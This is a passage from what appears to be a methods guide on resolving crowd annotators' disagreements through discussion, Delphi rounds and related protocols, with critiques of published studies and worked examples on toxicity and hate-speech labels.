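If a three-person group has a 50% chance of agreeing when no member calls the item subjective, that chance falls to about 33% when one member does and about 10% when all three do.

These answers can't predict which discussions will fail, because workers gave them after the discussion. Someone who has just spent two rounds failing to persuade a partner may call the item subjective for that reason. The answers are more useful for deciding what to do with an item once the group has finished.

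Reverse causation could also explain why groups with equal participation agreed less often. A worker who is convinced may type "good point" and stop, while one who still disagrees keeps writing. Among resolved sentences, equal participation was also associated with fewer correct answers, but the estimate is imprecise, with an interval for the odds ratio from 0.001 to 0.96. These results don't justify limiting how much the quieter members write.

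Schaekermann and colleagues were surprised that three people resolved fewer disputes than two, and they suggest that coordinating three people is harder. Simple counting is enough to explain it. Suppose each member independently switches labels with probability *s*, chooses "irresolvable" with probability *q* and otherwise keeps their label, with probability *k*. Two people agree if exactly one of them switches. Three people agree if the dissenter switches and the others don't, or if both of the others switch and the dissenter doesn't:

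$$P_2 = 2sk \qquad P_3 = sk^2 + s^2k = sk(1-q)$$

In this model, the group of three agrees at most half as often as the pair, however often people switch. With *s* = 0.30 and *q* = 0.05, the pair agrees 39% of the time and the group of three 19%. The model's odds ratio is always below 0.5, and the measured one is 0.51. A higher resolution rate alone isn't a good reason for a requester to switch to pairs, since the extra agreements may come only from needing fewer people to agree. The pairs in this study also formed by accident, when a member of the majority dropped out.

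Task type had no significant effect in the regression, but this doesn't show that the tasks were equally easy to resolve. The regression controls for the reasons groups gave for disagreeing, and workers cited fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence more often for the reviews than for the sentences. If sarcasm makes agreement harder because it lacks a clear definition, that effect is counted under "fuzzy definition" instead of task type. Workers wrote that the official definition of "lived in" had helped them agree and that the lack of one for sarcasm had held them back.

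All the intervals are probably too narrow. The researchers used stepwise selection to choose the variables, which tends to make the selected variables look stronger than they are. Many groups also discussed the same items, and a worker could belong to several groups, so the groups were not independent.

### Effect on accuracy

Schaekermann and colleagues used two control conditions to test whether the discussion itself made labels more accurate. In one, 24 workers reconsidered their labels after working on other items. In the other, 26 workers saw who had agreed or disagreed with them and then reconsidered without discussion. Each worker received an F1 score on 25 sentences with reference answers. Workers who had discussed the sentences scored significantly higher than both control groups, and higher than workers had scored with their independent labels. The control groups' scores did not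 differ significantly from each other or from the scores for the independent labels.

This study, unlike the MicroTalk experiments, could separate the effect of seeing a disagreement from the effect of reading an argument. Seeing only the votes produced no measurable gain, which is evidence against the idea that workers improve just by taking a second look or by following the majority.

The comparison between groups of 24 and 26 isn't conclusive, because groups that small will usually miss a difference of less than about 0.8 standard deviations, so seeing the votes could have had a moderate effect. The control groups also didn't have to write anything at the later stage, while everyone in a discussion wrote at least two messages. Writing reasons may therefore explain part of the gain, as it may have in McDonnell and colleagues' experiment. A third control group that wrote reasons but read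 none would have shown how much.

The assignment to conditions may also not have been random. Schaekermann and colleagues say it was, but the discussion condition had 316 people, while the two control groups had 50 in total. They also report recruiting 316 people, which doesn't account for the 50 in the control groups. If the conditions ran at different times, different kinds of workers may have signed up for each.

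The researchers left "irresolvable" answers out of the accuracy calculation because these are neither right nor wrong. This can raise accuracy even when nobody switches to a right answer. Suppose six of ten workers are right and two of the other four change to "irresolvable". Accuracy rises from 60% to 75% because only eight workers are now counted. The effect was probably small, since so few workers chose "irresolvable". But a requester should report the share of these answers separately, especially when comparing discussion with a condition in which workers choose "irresolvable" more or less often.

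Khadar and colleagues' re-analysis of the published data gives a better estimate of the gain: accuracy over 1,003 labels on 21 sentences rose from 47.2% to 48.9%, or by 17 labels. The row and column headings in their table seem to be swapped, because the number of labels for each kind of sentence stays constant only if the headings are reversed. Read that way, correct labels rose from 234 to 242 out of 258 on sentences that express the relation, and from 239 to 248 out of 745 on sentences that don't. Accuracy improved slightly on both kinds, so a general push towards one answer can't explain the gain.

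The re-analysis includes labels that nobody discussed, so the gain on disputed sentences may well have been larger. But on sentences that expressed no relation, two thirds of workers' labels still wrongly marked one. Discussion did not correct most of this shared error. A requester with this result would do better to rewrite the guidelines than to pay for more discussions.

The study had no reference answers for sarcasm, so nobody can score the reviews in the same way. Its accuracy result covers only the task that had a written standard.

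### Whether the groups avoided conformity

Schaekermann and colleagues also claim that their workflow discourages groupthink, in which members go along with the majority and suppress their doubts. For the 136 groups that began split two to one, they compared how often the group settled on the majority's label with how often it ended any other way, and found no significant difference (p = 0.44).

The published test statistic fits a split of 73 to 63, but it doesn't show which outcome was more common. If the majority's label won in 63 groups, the other 73 could all be wins for the dissenter, which would be remarkable, or they could be 60 unresolved items and 13 wins for the dissenter. In the second case, the majority would have won 63 of the 76 disputes that ended in agreement, or 83%. The test gives the same result either way because it counts unresolved items as evidence against groupthink.

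Counting majority and dissenter wins separately would not show whether people felt pressure to conform either. The majority wins if the dissenter switches, but the dissenter wins only if both of the others do. With the switching rates in the earlier example, the majority would win about twice as often as the dissenter even if nobody felt pressure to conform.

A better test would compare individuals. If the number of opponents alone puts pressure on people, a dissenter facing two opponents should switch more often than someone facing one. On sentences with reference answers, researchers could also check whether dissenters who started out right switched less often than those who started out wrong. Schaekermann and colleagues published their data, including the chats and every label before and after discussion, so others could run both comparisons. Dropouts would complicate the first comparison,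 because their absence created the pairs.

Khadar and colleagues report that workers felt "very sure" about 65.7% of labels before discussion and 66.4% afterwards, which is mildly reassuring. In the jury research that Schaekermann and colleagues cite, by contrast, groups that had to agree became more confident. But people can give way without feeling surer, so steady confidence doesn't rule out conformity.

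### A bonus that rewarded agreement

The payment rule worked against the rest of the design. Workers could earn an extra $0.50 for each disputed item if everyone in their group chose the expert answer, which could be "irresolvable". The bonus was meant to encourage workers to argue seriously and find the right answer, but requiring everyone to choose it gives a dissenter a reason to give in.

Suppose a dissenter is 80% sure of their own label and can see that the other two won't change theirs. Holding out earns nothing, because the group will not be unanimous. Joining the others has a 20% chance of earning the bonus, so it is worth $0.10 on average. If the requester instead paid each worker for their own correct answer, holding out would be worth $0.40 and joining would still be worth $0.10.

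With ten disputed items, the bonuses could add up to $5, compared with $6 for completing all four stages, so workers had reason to take them seriously. Hiding the final labels doesn't remove the incentive, because members can say in the chat how they intend to vote.

Few items had an expert answer, so the researchers paid a bonus to every group that agreed on one of the two original labels, but not to groups that unanimously chose "irresolvable". They decided this at the end, and it may not have influenced anyone's answers, but a requester who announced such a rule would be paying workers to agree. Flat pay for taking part is safer unless there is a reference answer, in which case the requester can reward individual accuracy.

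### When to stop

Limiting the number of rounds controls the cost, but the items left unresolved are not necessarily undecidable. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, asked panels of three sleep technologists to assign 30-second stretches of sleep recordings to one of five stages. The experts disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches. Each expert then took one turn reviewing the disputes, citing a guideline rule each time. Full agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all stretches, but 1,667 disputes (37%) remained unresolved.

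The person who went first could not respond to the other two. Some of the 1,667 disputes might have been resolved with one more turn, so they shouldn't all be treated as unanswerable. The 2018 workflow handles this better because members state their reasons in one round and can respond to each other in the next, which is a sensible minimum for any group.

Disputes were more likely to persist when some panel members cited a feature of the recording and others didn't. For slow-wave activity (the large, slow brain waves of deep sleep), the odds of staying unresolved were about 167 times as high. This is partly due to the form's design. An expert who chooses deep sleep has to cite a rule for it, and those rules mention slow waves, so experts who still disagree about the stage will tend to cite different features. But the requester can still use the citations to see what the experts disagree about,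 which a list of votes wouldn't show.

Differences in how the experts viewed the data also mattered. The odds of an unresolved dispute were about 2.3 times as high when only some of them had switched on a frequency filter. In an early face-to-face session, changing the display settings ended some disagreements without further argument. Before a third round, it's worth checking that everyone is looking at the same thing, such as the full review rather than a shortened version.

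After two rounds, the requester can decide what to do from the point that still divides the group:

| What members still disagree about | What to do |
|---|---|
| Whether the item contains some word or detail | Point to the passage and allow one more round |
| A fact that the item doesn't give | Stop and look for context, unless the guidelines say how to treat missing facts |
| What a term in the guidelines means | Stop and ask the requester for a ruling if the task has a standard |
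| How to weigh facts that everyone accepts | Stop and record the item as unresolved |

The table combines the reasons workers gave in 2018 with the sorting of items by ambiguity and disagreement. No experiment has compared the table with a fixed limit. A simple test for allowing another round is whether the last one produced a new fact, rule or reading of the item. If two people have each repeated their view on whether "You are an adult" is condescending enough to count as toxic, a third round will mostly frustrate them.

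An unresolved item should keep its separate labels, with a note of whether members remained split or declared it irresolvable. On a task with a standard, the requester can still issue a ruling, but should store it as a ruling and not as the group's agreement. The discussion is also worth keeping. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Presence of Ambiguity*, Schaekermann reports an experiment in which ten medical generalists diagnosed difficult cases more accurately after reading specialists' discussions of them. Crowd workers' arguments may be less useful to later readers, but the requester can at least use them to identify which rule to rewrite.

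## Running anonymous rounds of labelling and feedback

The Delphi method avoids the scheduling problems of live chat by replacing the conversation with a series of questionnaires. Participants answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and answer again.

*An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. Dalkey and Helmer worked at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force. According to heise's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, they asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Nobody could look up the answer, so they had to combine the experts' opinions.

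*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) lists three features of the method, each meant to reduce a particular problem. Anonymity weakens the influence of dominant people. With controlled feedback, participants see only a summary between rounds, which leaves out irrelevant remarks. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median of the last round, so participants don't have to reach agreement.

Crowd workers rarely know each other, so anonymity probably helps them less than it helps a panel of colleagues with different ranks. They can still see what most others answered and may follow the majority for that reason alone.

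### One comment through three rounds

A requester could adapt the method to annotation like this:

1. Each annotator rates the item alone, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (very toxic), and gives a reason in one sentence.
2. The requester removes names, merges duplicate reasons, and calculates the median and the range that contains the middle half of the ratings.
3. Each annotator sees their own rating, the summary and the reasons. They then rate the item again and can reply to a reason.
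4. The requester repeats steps 2 and 3 until the ratings stop moving, and stores the ratings from every round.

Suppose five annotators rate the comment "Bless your heart, you tried." In the American South, "bless your heart" can be a polite way to call someone a fool. The guidelines count condescension as toxic, and the reference rating is 60. These are invented ratings:

| Annotator | Reason in round 1 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
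|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "It's a kind thing to say" | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| B | "They're praising the effort" | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| C | "Friendly, maybe a bit patronising" | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| D | "Where I grew up, 'bless your heart' means you're an idiot" | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| E | "'You tried' means 'you failed'" | 70 | 65 | 65 |
| Median | | 20 | 50 | 55 |
| Middle half | | 15–60 | 40–60 | 50–60 |

Before round 2, everyone sees the median rating of 20, the range of the middle half of the ratings (15 to 60), and the five reasons. A and C, who didn't know the idiom, raise their ratings. B keeps the same rating and replies that plenty of people use the phrase sincerely. Before round 3, everyone sees B's reply and the new median of 50, and the ratings hardly change.

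Now suppose that the requester shows only the numbers. A, B and C are at or near the median and have no reason to change. D and E see that they are far above it and wonder whether they misread a friendly comment. They lower their ratings to 40 and 45 in round 2, and to 30 and 35 in round 3. The median stays at 20 throughout, while the mean falls from 35 to 22. The annotators now agree much more, but their ratings are on average further from the reference rating.

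### Feedback by statistics or by reasons

Experiments have produced mixed evidence for the example's assumption that reasons help. Dalkey asked students almanac-style questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. In one group, students had to give reasons if their second answer lay outside the middle half of the first-round answers, and everyone read these reasons before round 3. A control group received only statistics. The reasons did not make the group's answers more accurate. In another of his experiments, which also passed on reasons but had no control group without them, the answers were most accurate in round 2 and then got worse.

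Rowe and Wright (1996) got a different result when they compared three groups of forecasters. One group answered again without feedback, one saw means and medians, and one saw other people's reasons without any averages. As they report in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001), accuracy improved most in the group that saw reasons. People in that group were less inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, unlike the larger changes in the other two groups.

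The type of question may explain the difference. A student who reads why someone else guessed a certain number of African telephones mostly gains another guess. Dalkey points out that his experiments passed on only more opinions and never hard information, which might have worked better. The other annotators can check D's explanation of the idiom, a rule in the guidelines or a word they overlooked, but they can't check a comment like "It just feels rude to me".

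In the closest annotation study, Schaekermann and colleagues compared letting annotators discuss items with showing them only the votes. The results also favour sharing reasons, though they come from small groups.

In some versions of Delphi, only the outliers give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a series of four questionnaires in which people whose answers fall outside the middle half defend or re-evaluate those answers. This saves writing, but it works badly with five annotators. In the example, only A and E lie outside the middle half, so nobody would ask D about the idiom. Rowe and Wright tentatively recommend asking everyone, partly because people can give the same answer for different reasons.

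They also recommend showing the average along with the reasons. Their own experiment tested reasons without averages, and the other study they cite compared reasons plus averages with averages alone, so neither shows that adding the average to the reasons helps. A cautious requester could show the reasons first and hold back the numbers until everyone has revised. Dalkey suggested a milder form of feedback, in which each person learns only where they rank in the group. E would then know that their rating was the highest, but not that most others were at 20 or below, so they would have no number to move towards.

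### When to stop

A requester who wants consensus might keep running rounds until all ratings lie within 25 points of each other. When the annotators in the example see only statistics, they reach that point in round 3, with ratings from 10 to 35, although the reference rating is 60. They don't reach it when they also see reasons, because B is at 20 and E is at 65. Under this rule, the requester would accept the worse result and send the better one to another round, where B would face more pressure to give in.

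Rowe and Wright advise stopping when the answers are stable. They consider it a mistake to run more rounds to force consensus when panelists have settled on different answers for good reasons. For toxicity ratings, "stable" could mean that the median has moved by no more than 5 points and nobody's rating has moved by more than 10. Both versions of the example meet this test in round 3. Once the answers are stable, another round would probably change little, but the median could still be wrong.

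Three rounds are usually enough, though the evidence is thin. In one study that Rowe and Wright cite, the quality of estimates rose until round 4, and in another, accuracy fell after round 3. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that most of the convergence came between the first two rounds.

Convergence doesn't show that a question has a right answer. Dalkey and Rourke (1971), in *Experimental Assessment of Delphi Procedures with Group Value Judgments*, asked students to rate what mattered in higher education and for quality of life. Their ratings converged about as much as answers to factual questions do. Dalkey and Rourke took this as support for using Delphi on value judgments, but people can also converge because they follow one another.

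Medical panels have a better reason to aim for consensus, since a patient's record needs one diagnosis. Besides the sleep panels, Schaekermann and colleagues had specialists grade photographs of the retina remotely, reviewing disputed images in turn until they agreed. Taking turns lets each specialist answer the one before, but the order can affect the result. In Delphi, everyone revises at the same time from the same summary, so nobody's opinion gains weight by coming first.

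Every extra round also gives people a chance to drop out. If each of five annotators has a 20% chance of leaving before each new round, all five complete three rounds only 11% of the time. Dropouts can also make it look as if annotators have moved closer to agreement. If B left after round 2, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings in round 3 would be 15 points instead of 45, even though nobody had persuaded B. Comparisons between rounds should include only annotators who took part in both, and the requester should keep the last rating of anyone who leaves.

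A somewhat larger panel would leave more room for dropouts. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 people, but the few studies that compared panels of 3 to 11 found no clear difference in accuracy.

### How much accuracy the rounds add

In Dalkey's experiments, the group median moved closer to the true answer between rounds 1 and 2 on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and was equally accurate on 80. None of the 11 groups got worse on more questions than it improved on, but the average improvement was small.

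He also compared questionnaires with face-to-face meetings. Two groups of five graduate students answered half of 20 questions in discussion and half by questionnaire. The questionnaire group's median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on 7. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Dalkey cites another study, of economic forecasts, in which Delphi did better on 13 of 16 indices and worse on 2, but the comparison groups could use any method they liked.

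Participants might also improve just by thinking again. When one group answered again a day later without feedback, 9 of its 20 medians improved and 9 got worse. In a parallel group that received feedback, 8 improved and 5 got worse. In a second group without feedback, 4 improved and 7 got worse. Dalkey concludes that the gain depends on feedback, and says that the groups without it "showed definite improvement" once they received it. That is true of only one of the two groups, since in the other, 6 medians improved after feedback and 6 got worse.

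Later work makes the benefit of feedback look even less certain. Rowe and Wright cite two studies in which people who answered again without feedback did at least as well as Delphi groups. They suspect the feedback gave too little information, since it was mostly averages. A requester who tests Delphi rounds should therefore have some annotators rate the same items again without seeing anything new.

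Rowe and Wright's overall count is more favourable to Delphi. It was more accurate than averaging independent answers in 12 studies, less accurate in 2, and tied in 2. It was more accurate than ordinary group meetings in 5 studies and less accurate in 1. Their earlier review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), reports two ties with group meetings, and the abstract of the 2001 chapter reports one.

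Only 5 of Delphi's 12 wins over independent answers were significant increases in accuracy, and two of those may come from the same data. In the other seven, Delphi did better only under some conditions or by a margin that could be due to chance. The two losses were sizeable, with one set of Delphi groups ending up less accurate than in its first round on seven of eight items, and the other on three of four. Rowe and Wright accept that the improvement may not be worth the time and money.

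In *Comparing Face-to-Face Meetings, Nominal Groups, Delphi and Prediction Markets*, Graefe tested 227 people on ten factual questions and found no significant overall difference between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and equally accurate on eight. However, the task did not involve knowledge spread across the group. Rowe and Wright make the same point about one comparison they count as a tie, in which all panelists had the same information and so had nothing to learn from each other.

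This may be the most important limit for annotation, because all the annotators read the same comment. Rounds can still help if annotators know different slang, notice different details or remember different parts of the guidelines. Their expertise also matters. In one study that Rowe and Wright describe, company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on others.

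Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, judged the usual form of the Delphi method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Rowe and Wright defend the method but note that most experiments used students, artificial questions and simplified feedback, so the results may not describe a full Delphi. Applying these results to crowd labels requires further extrapolation, since nearly all of the studies asked for numerical estimates or forecasts.

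### Why other people's answers can help or mislead

Averaging reduces only random error, as Yaniv (2012) explains, so like a majority vote, it doesn't correct a mistake that most people share. Feedback between rounds can reduce a shared bias only if people who don't have it influence the others.

Dalkey explains the gain by dividing participants into "holdouts", who keep their first answer, and "swingers", who change it. In his data, the holdouts were usually more accurate to begin with. Suppose a share *h* of the group holds out, with an average answer of *H*. The swingers start with an average of *S* and move a fraction *c* of the way to the group mean. The group mean then changes by

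$$\Delta M = c\,h\,(1-h)\,(H-S)$$

The mean moves towards the holdouts, which helps if they are closer to the truth. In the example with statistics alone, A, B and C kept their ratings, which averaged 15. D and E started at an average of 65 and moved three quarters of the way to the mean of 35. This changed the mean by 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.4 × (15 − 65) = −9, from 35 to 26, which is further from the reference rating of 60.

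D and E moved because they were far from the median. In Dalkey's experiments, people were more likely to change their answer the further it was from the median, and they were drawn much more strongly to the median than to the true answer. This does little harm when the median is roughly right, but when most annotators misread an item in the same way, the few who understand it are furthest from the median and so the most likely to change their answers.

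The same reasoning helps reconcile two experiments on social influence. *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz et al., 2011) found that seeing others' estimates made people's own estimates more alike without making the group more accurate. *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker et al., 2017) found that the group average improved when everyone had equal influence, because people with better first estimates revised them less.

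If everyone moves the same fraction of the way to the mean, the spread shrinks but the mean stays the same, as Lorenz and colleagues found. If better-informed people move less, the mean shifts towards them, as Becker and colleagues found. Lorenz and colleagues emphasise the loss of diversity, while Becker and colleagues emphasise the accuracy of the average, which can improve even as diversity falls. Becker and colleagues also found that a group with one very influential member tends to follow that member, whether or not they are right. A Delphi median avoids this by giving everyone the same weight, but a single persuasive reason that everyone reads could have a similar effect.

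Both experiments used numerical estimates. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* is closer to labelling, because participants chose between fixed answers and saw only a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Even so, it reports substantial social influence.

With a yes/no label, an annotator who reads a mildly persuasive reason can only keep their label or switch it. If the two people in the minority of a 3–2 vote switch, the vote becomes 5–0 and the majority label stays the same. Asking for a percentage instead, such as "70% likely to be toxic", lets annotators make small changes that the requester can see.

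Anonymity doesn't remove all social pressure. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that panelists may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status even when it is a poor indicator of expertise. Requesters can collect confidence ratings without showing them to other annotators.

Confidence ratings are still useful for deciding which items need another round. Dalkey could not use members' confidence to pick out a more accurate subgroup, but a group's average confidence and the spread of its first answers both predicted how accurate its median would be. On the questions that groups felt surest about, the median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 if the answers were close together and about 4.8 if they were widely scattered. Dalkey also found that when a group started out very accurate, further changes usually made its answer worse. A requester can therefore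 skip later rounds for items with close first answers and high average confidence, while checking a sample of them for misreadings that everyone shares.

The spread of the final ratings is a less reliable guide to accuracy than the spread in the first round. In Dalkey's second rounds, groups made larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread, because the answers had converged faster than they had become accurate. If the requester uses agreement as a sign of quality, they should use first-round agreement.

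### Adding a discussion between the rounds

D could explain the idiom in one sentence, but B's doubt is harder to settle in writing. B might want to ask how often people use the phrase sincerely and whether "you tried" makes the insult more likely. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion for questions like these. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes it for experts who advise on conservation.

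*Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) describes a protocol in which a diverse group of experts first clarify what the questions mean. Each expert then privately gives a best estimate and a range, and sees how it compares with the others' estimates. A facilitator then leads a discussion, everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine the results.

The requester could use the ranges in the same way as when selecting items. If B gave a range from 10 to 30, that would suggest a real disagreement with D, while a range from 10 to 70 would be a reason to look for the missing context.

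There is little evidence that talking between rounds makes the final estimates more accurate than written feedback does. Rowe and Wright reviewed comparisons between Delphi and the nominal group technique, in which people estimate alone, talk, and then estimate alone again. Some studies found the nominal group technique more accurate, one found Delphi more accurate, and several found no notable difference. Rowe and Wright prefer Delphi because it costs less and doesn't require people to meet. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, studied IDEA in natural resource management, where experts estimate quantities, so we can only guess how useful it would be for toxicity labels.

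Wright and Rowe, in *Group-based judgmental forecasting*, conclude that opinion changes after a discussion are most likely to be appropriate when the group is varied and the minority's view has some protection. A private second estimate provides part of that protection, because B can hear D's arguments and keep a low rating without announcing it. The facilitator can provide the rest by asking D to explain the idiom before telling anyone how the group voted. To limit the number of meetings, the requester can start with written reasons and hold discussions only for comments whose ratings are still far apart after round 2.

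## Adapting the protocol to moral and value-laden labels

An annotator can learn from another annotator's explanation that "bless your heart" is sometimes an insult. It's less obvious what they should learn from someone who understands a comment the same way but judges it more harshly. Before arranging a discussion about labels like "hateful" or "degrading", the requester therefore has to choose between prescriptive labelling, which applies one stated standard, and descriptive labelling, which records what different people think.

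Suppose the item is the comment "Nothing personal, but I wouldn't want an immigrant teaching my kids." The platform bans calls to exclude people because of where they come from. Annotators may disagree about whether a parent's preference is a call for exclusion, and some will find the comment hateful whatever the rule covers. The two aims lead to different protocols for this one comment:

| Design choice | Apply the platform's rule | Learn what people think |
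|---|---|---|
| Question | "Does this comment call for excluding people because of their origin?" | "Do you find this comment hateful?" |
| Group | People trained on the rule, including some who know how such remarks are used | People from each population whose views matter, in known proportions |
| Instructions | Argue from the rule, even if you would have written a different one | Explain your view, without trying to win |
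| Use of discussion | Work out which reading of the rule fits | Clear up misread words and missing context |
| Consensus rule | Agree if possible, otherwise ask the requester for a ruling | No consensus, and everyone privately keeps or changes their own label |
| Output | One label with its reason, marked as a ruling if the group stayed split | All the labels and reasons, before and after discussion |

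An annotator who finds the comment vile but thinks the rule doesn't cover it should answer "no" in the first protocol and "yes" in the second. If the instructions mix the two questions, the group may spend its time arguing about which one to answer.

Small changes in a question's wording can change how annotators answer. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less likely to say that a rule had been broken than that the relevant features were present, perhaps because they were thinking of the penalty. Annotators might likewise agree that the comment expresses a wish to keep immigrants out of a job, yet hesitate to say that it breaks a rule. The requester should ask the same question before and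 after the discussion, because a change in answers caused by new wording may otherwise look like an effect of the arguments.

### Choosing who takes part

In descriptive labelling, the mix of annotators can decide the result. Suppose 70% of immigrants and 40% of other people find the comment hateful. If immigrants make up a tenth of the annotators, 43% of all labels will be "hateful". If they make up half, the share rises to 55%, which changes the majority label even though opinion within each group is the same.

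*Jury Learning* (2022) describes a system that predicts how individual annotators would label a comment and lets a content moderator choose the composition of the jury whose predicted labels count. The jurors never talk to each other. This is a useful alternative to discussion when a platform has to make one decision but people's values differ, because the moderator must state whose judgment they are relying on, although the system doesn't determine which composition is right.

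Demographic quotas alone may miss the differences that matter. Fleisig and colleagues cite studies of hate speech in which gender and education did not predict annotators' disagreements well. Race was a better predictor in one of them, as were people's use of social media and whether they saw toxic content online as a problem. For the comment about teachers, it may be worth recruiting people who have been refused work because of their origin, as well as counting how many immigrants take part.

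Discussion also reduces how much a sample of opinions can tell the requester, because members of a group influence each other. If *n* people talk in groups of *m*, and the labels within a group have a correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as this number of independent people:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With 300 people in groups of three and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 188. The requester should estimate the spread of opinion from the independent labels, and use the revised labels to see how people's views change when they hear each other's reasons.

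### Moral debates in groups of three

Groups can sometimes agree even when their members start far apart. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan et al., 2019) studied 3,288 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires and 582 at a TED conference in Vancouver. Participants rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how sure they were. One scenario described an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy, and another described a family in hiding who smother a crying baby to keep soldiers from finding them.

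Groups of three then had two minutes to discuss each scenario. They wrote down a shared rating, or an X if they couldn't agree, and the researchers told them neither outcome had an advantage. In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the scenarios again in private. An article from TED reports that more than a third of the groups that started with completely opposite views reached consensus.

Groups agreed less often when their first ratings were further apart. They agreed more often when the person with the middle rating was confident and when the people with extreme ratings were not, particularly those who found the action least acceptable. The middle person's rating had the most influence on the group's shared rating, especially when that person was confident. Navajas and colleagues call confident people with middle ratings "confident grays" and conclude that they acted as mediators.

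The researchers inferred this from the ratings, not from what people said. They could rule out averaging, with or without extra weight for confident members, because neither rule would give the middle person so much influence. But they didn't assign people to be confident or unsure, so a requester can't assume that placing a confident moderate in each group would produce the same result.

Consensus on an 11-point scale is also easier than consensus on a yes/no label. People who start at 2 and 8 can settle on 5, even though neither believed it at first. If they have to choose between "hateful" and "not hateful", one has to give way completely. Yes/no labels would probably produce fewer agreements or more people giving in, but the experiment didn't test which.

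The second private ratings give some idea of whether people meant what they had agreed to. In groups that reached consensus, the first rating of the person at one extreme helped predict the revised rating of the person at the other, with a regression weight of 0.33. The weight was close to zero in groups that failed to agree, and in artificial groups that the researchers assembled from 98 students who had rated the scenarios twice without discussing them. So answering twice doesn't explain the link. Persuasion might, but someone who has just helped write down a 5 may also repeat it a few minutes later to be consistent.

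### When discussion makes a group more extreme

Group polarization means that a group's average opinion becomes more extreme after discussion. Navajas and colleagues cite earlier studies that found it in attitudes to gender equality, race, punishment and religion. The name can mislead a requester, because members' opinions may also move closer together. If three annotators rate the severity of a comment at 60, 70 and 80 out of 100 before discussion and at 80, 85 and 90 afterwards, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings halves, but the average rises from 70 to 85.

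In the Buenos Aires debates, the average private rating moved away from the middle of the scale 41.1% of the time, moved towards it 42.5% of the time, and stayed equally extreme the remaining 16.4%. The moves towards the middle were larger, averaging 1.49 points compared with 1.11 for moves away. These results don't support a general expectation that moral discussions make people more extreme, though they come from two-minute conversations among people who had chosen to attend the same event.

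The starting ratings partly explain which way a group moved. Navajas and colleagues give the example of a group that starts at 0, 9 and 10. Its average is 6.3, but the middle person is at 9. If everyone moves towards that person, the average becomes more extreme because the lone dissenter at 0 has the furthest to move. If the group had started at 0, 5 and 10, the other two would have moved towards 5. Requesters who use a severity scale should therefore report how the average moved as well as how much the ratings converged.

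The average and the spread can both stay the same while individuals change their minds. Suppose annotators A, B, C and D rate a comment 10, 20, 60 and 80 before a discussion and 60, 10, 20 and 80 afterwards. The four numbers are the same, but only D has kept the same rating. Kendall's rank correlation (τ) detects this change. It is the share of annotator pairs that keep their order after the discussion minus the share that swap. Here, four of the six pairs keep their order and two swap, so τ is 0.33. If everyone had moved by the same amount, τ would be 1.

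Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used this measure on two online deliberative polls covering 32 countries, with 6,342 and 1,529 participants. On 97% of opinion questions in the first poll and 93% in the second, people who deliberated had a lower rank correlation than controls, who only answered the surveys. Comparing against controls accounts for the answers people change whenever they take a survey twice. These percentages measure how widespread the reshuffling was, not how large. The polls also asked about opinions, so a similar experiment on hate-speech labels could turn out differently.

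### What people think after the group has gone

A group's joint answer can differ from its members' private views, both before and after they meet. Keshmirian (2022) had groups of four or five people judge moral dilemmas privately, then together, then privately again. In each dilemma, someone violated a moral principle to benefit the greatest number of people. In the first experiment, groups that met face to face accepted such actions more than their members did privately, either before or after the meeting.

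The proposed explanation is that sharing a decision makes it temporarily less upsetting to approve of breaking a norm. Whatever the reason, a requester who stores only the group's answer would record a judgment that some members no longer hold once they are alone. The same design would work well for annotation because it keeps the independent, joint and revised labels separate. It would, however, need some annotators to judge the items twice without meeting, as in a test of Delphi rounds.

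Collecting revised labels privately doesn't remove social influence, however. *When Group Influence Is More or Less Likely* (2019) found that participants often matched a group's moral judgment even when it went against a widely accepted norm, and did so more on ambiguous issues. They generally agreed with the group in private later, too. An annotator who gives in during a discussion may therefore sincerely repeat the group's label in a private vote, and the vote won't show that the group's unanimity started the change.

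Growing confidence doesn't show that a moral disagreement has been settled. *Moral discourse boosts confidence in moral judgments* (2021) measured people's confidence before and after they encountered a moral discussion of a controversial issue. The discussion made them more confident, although some philosophers argue that people should become less sure when an equally competent person disagrees with them. If annotators rate their confidence again after a debate about the immigrant teacher, higher ratings may mean only that they have rehearsed their own side.

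### Would another jury give the same verdict?

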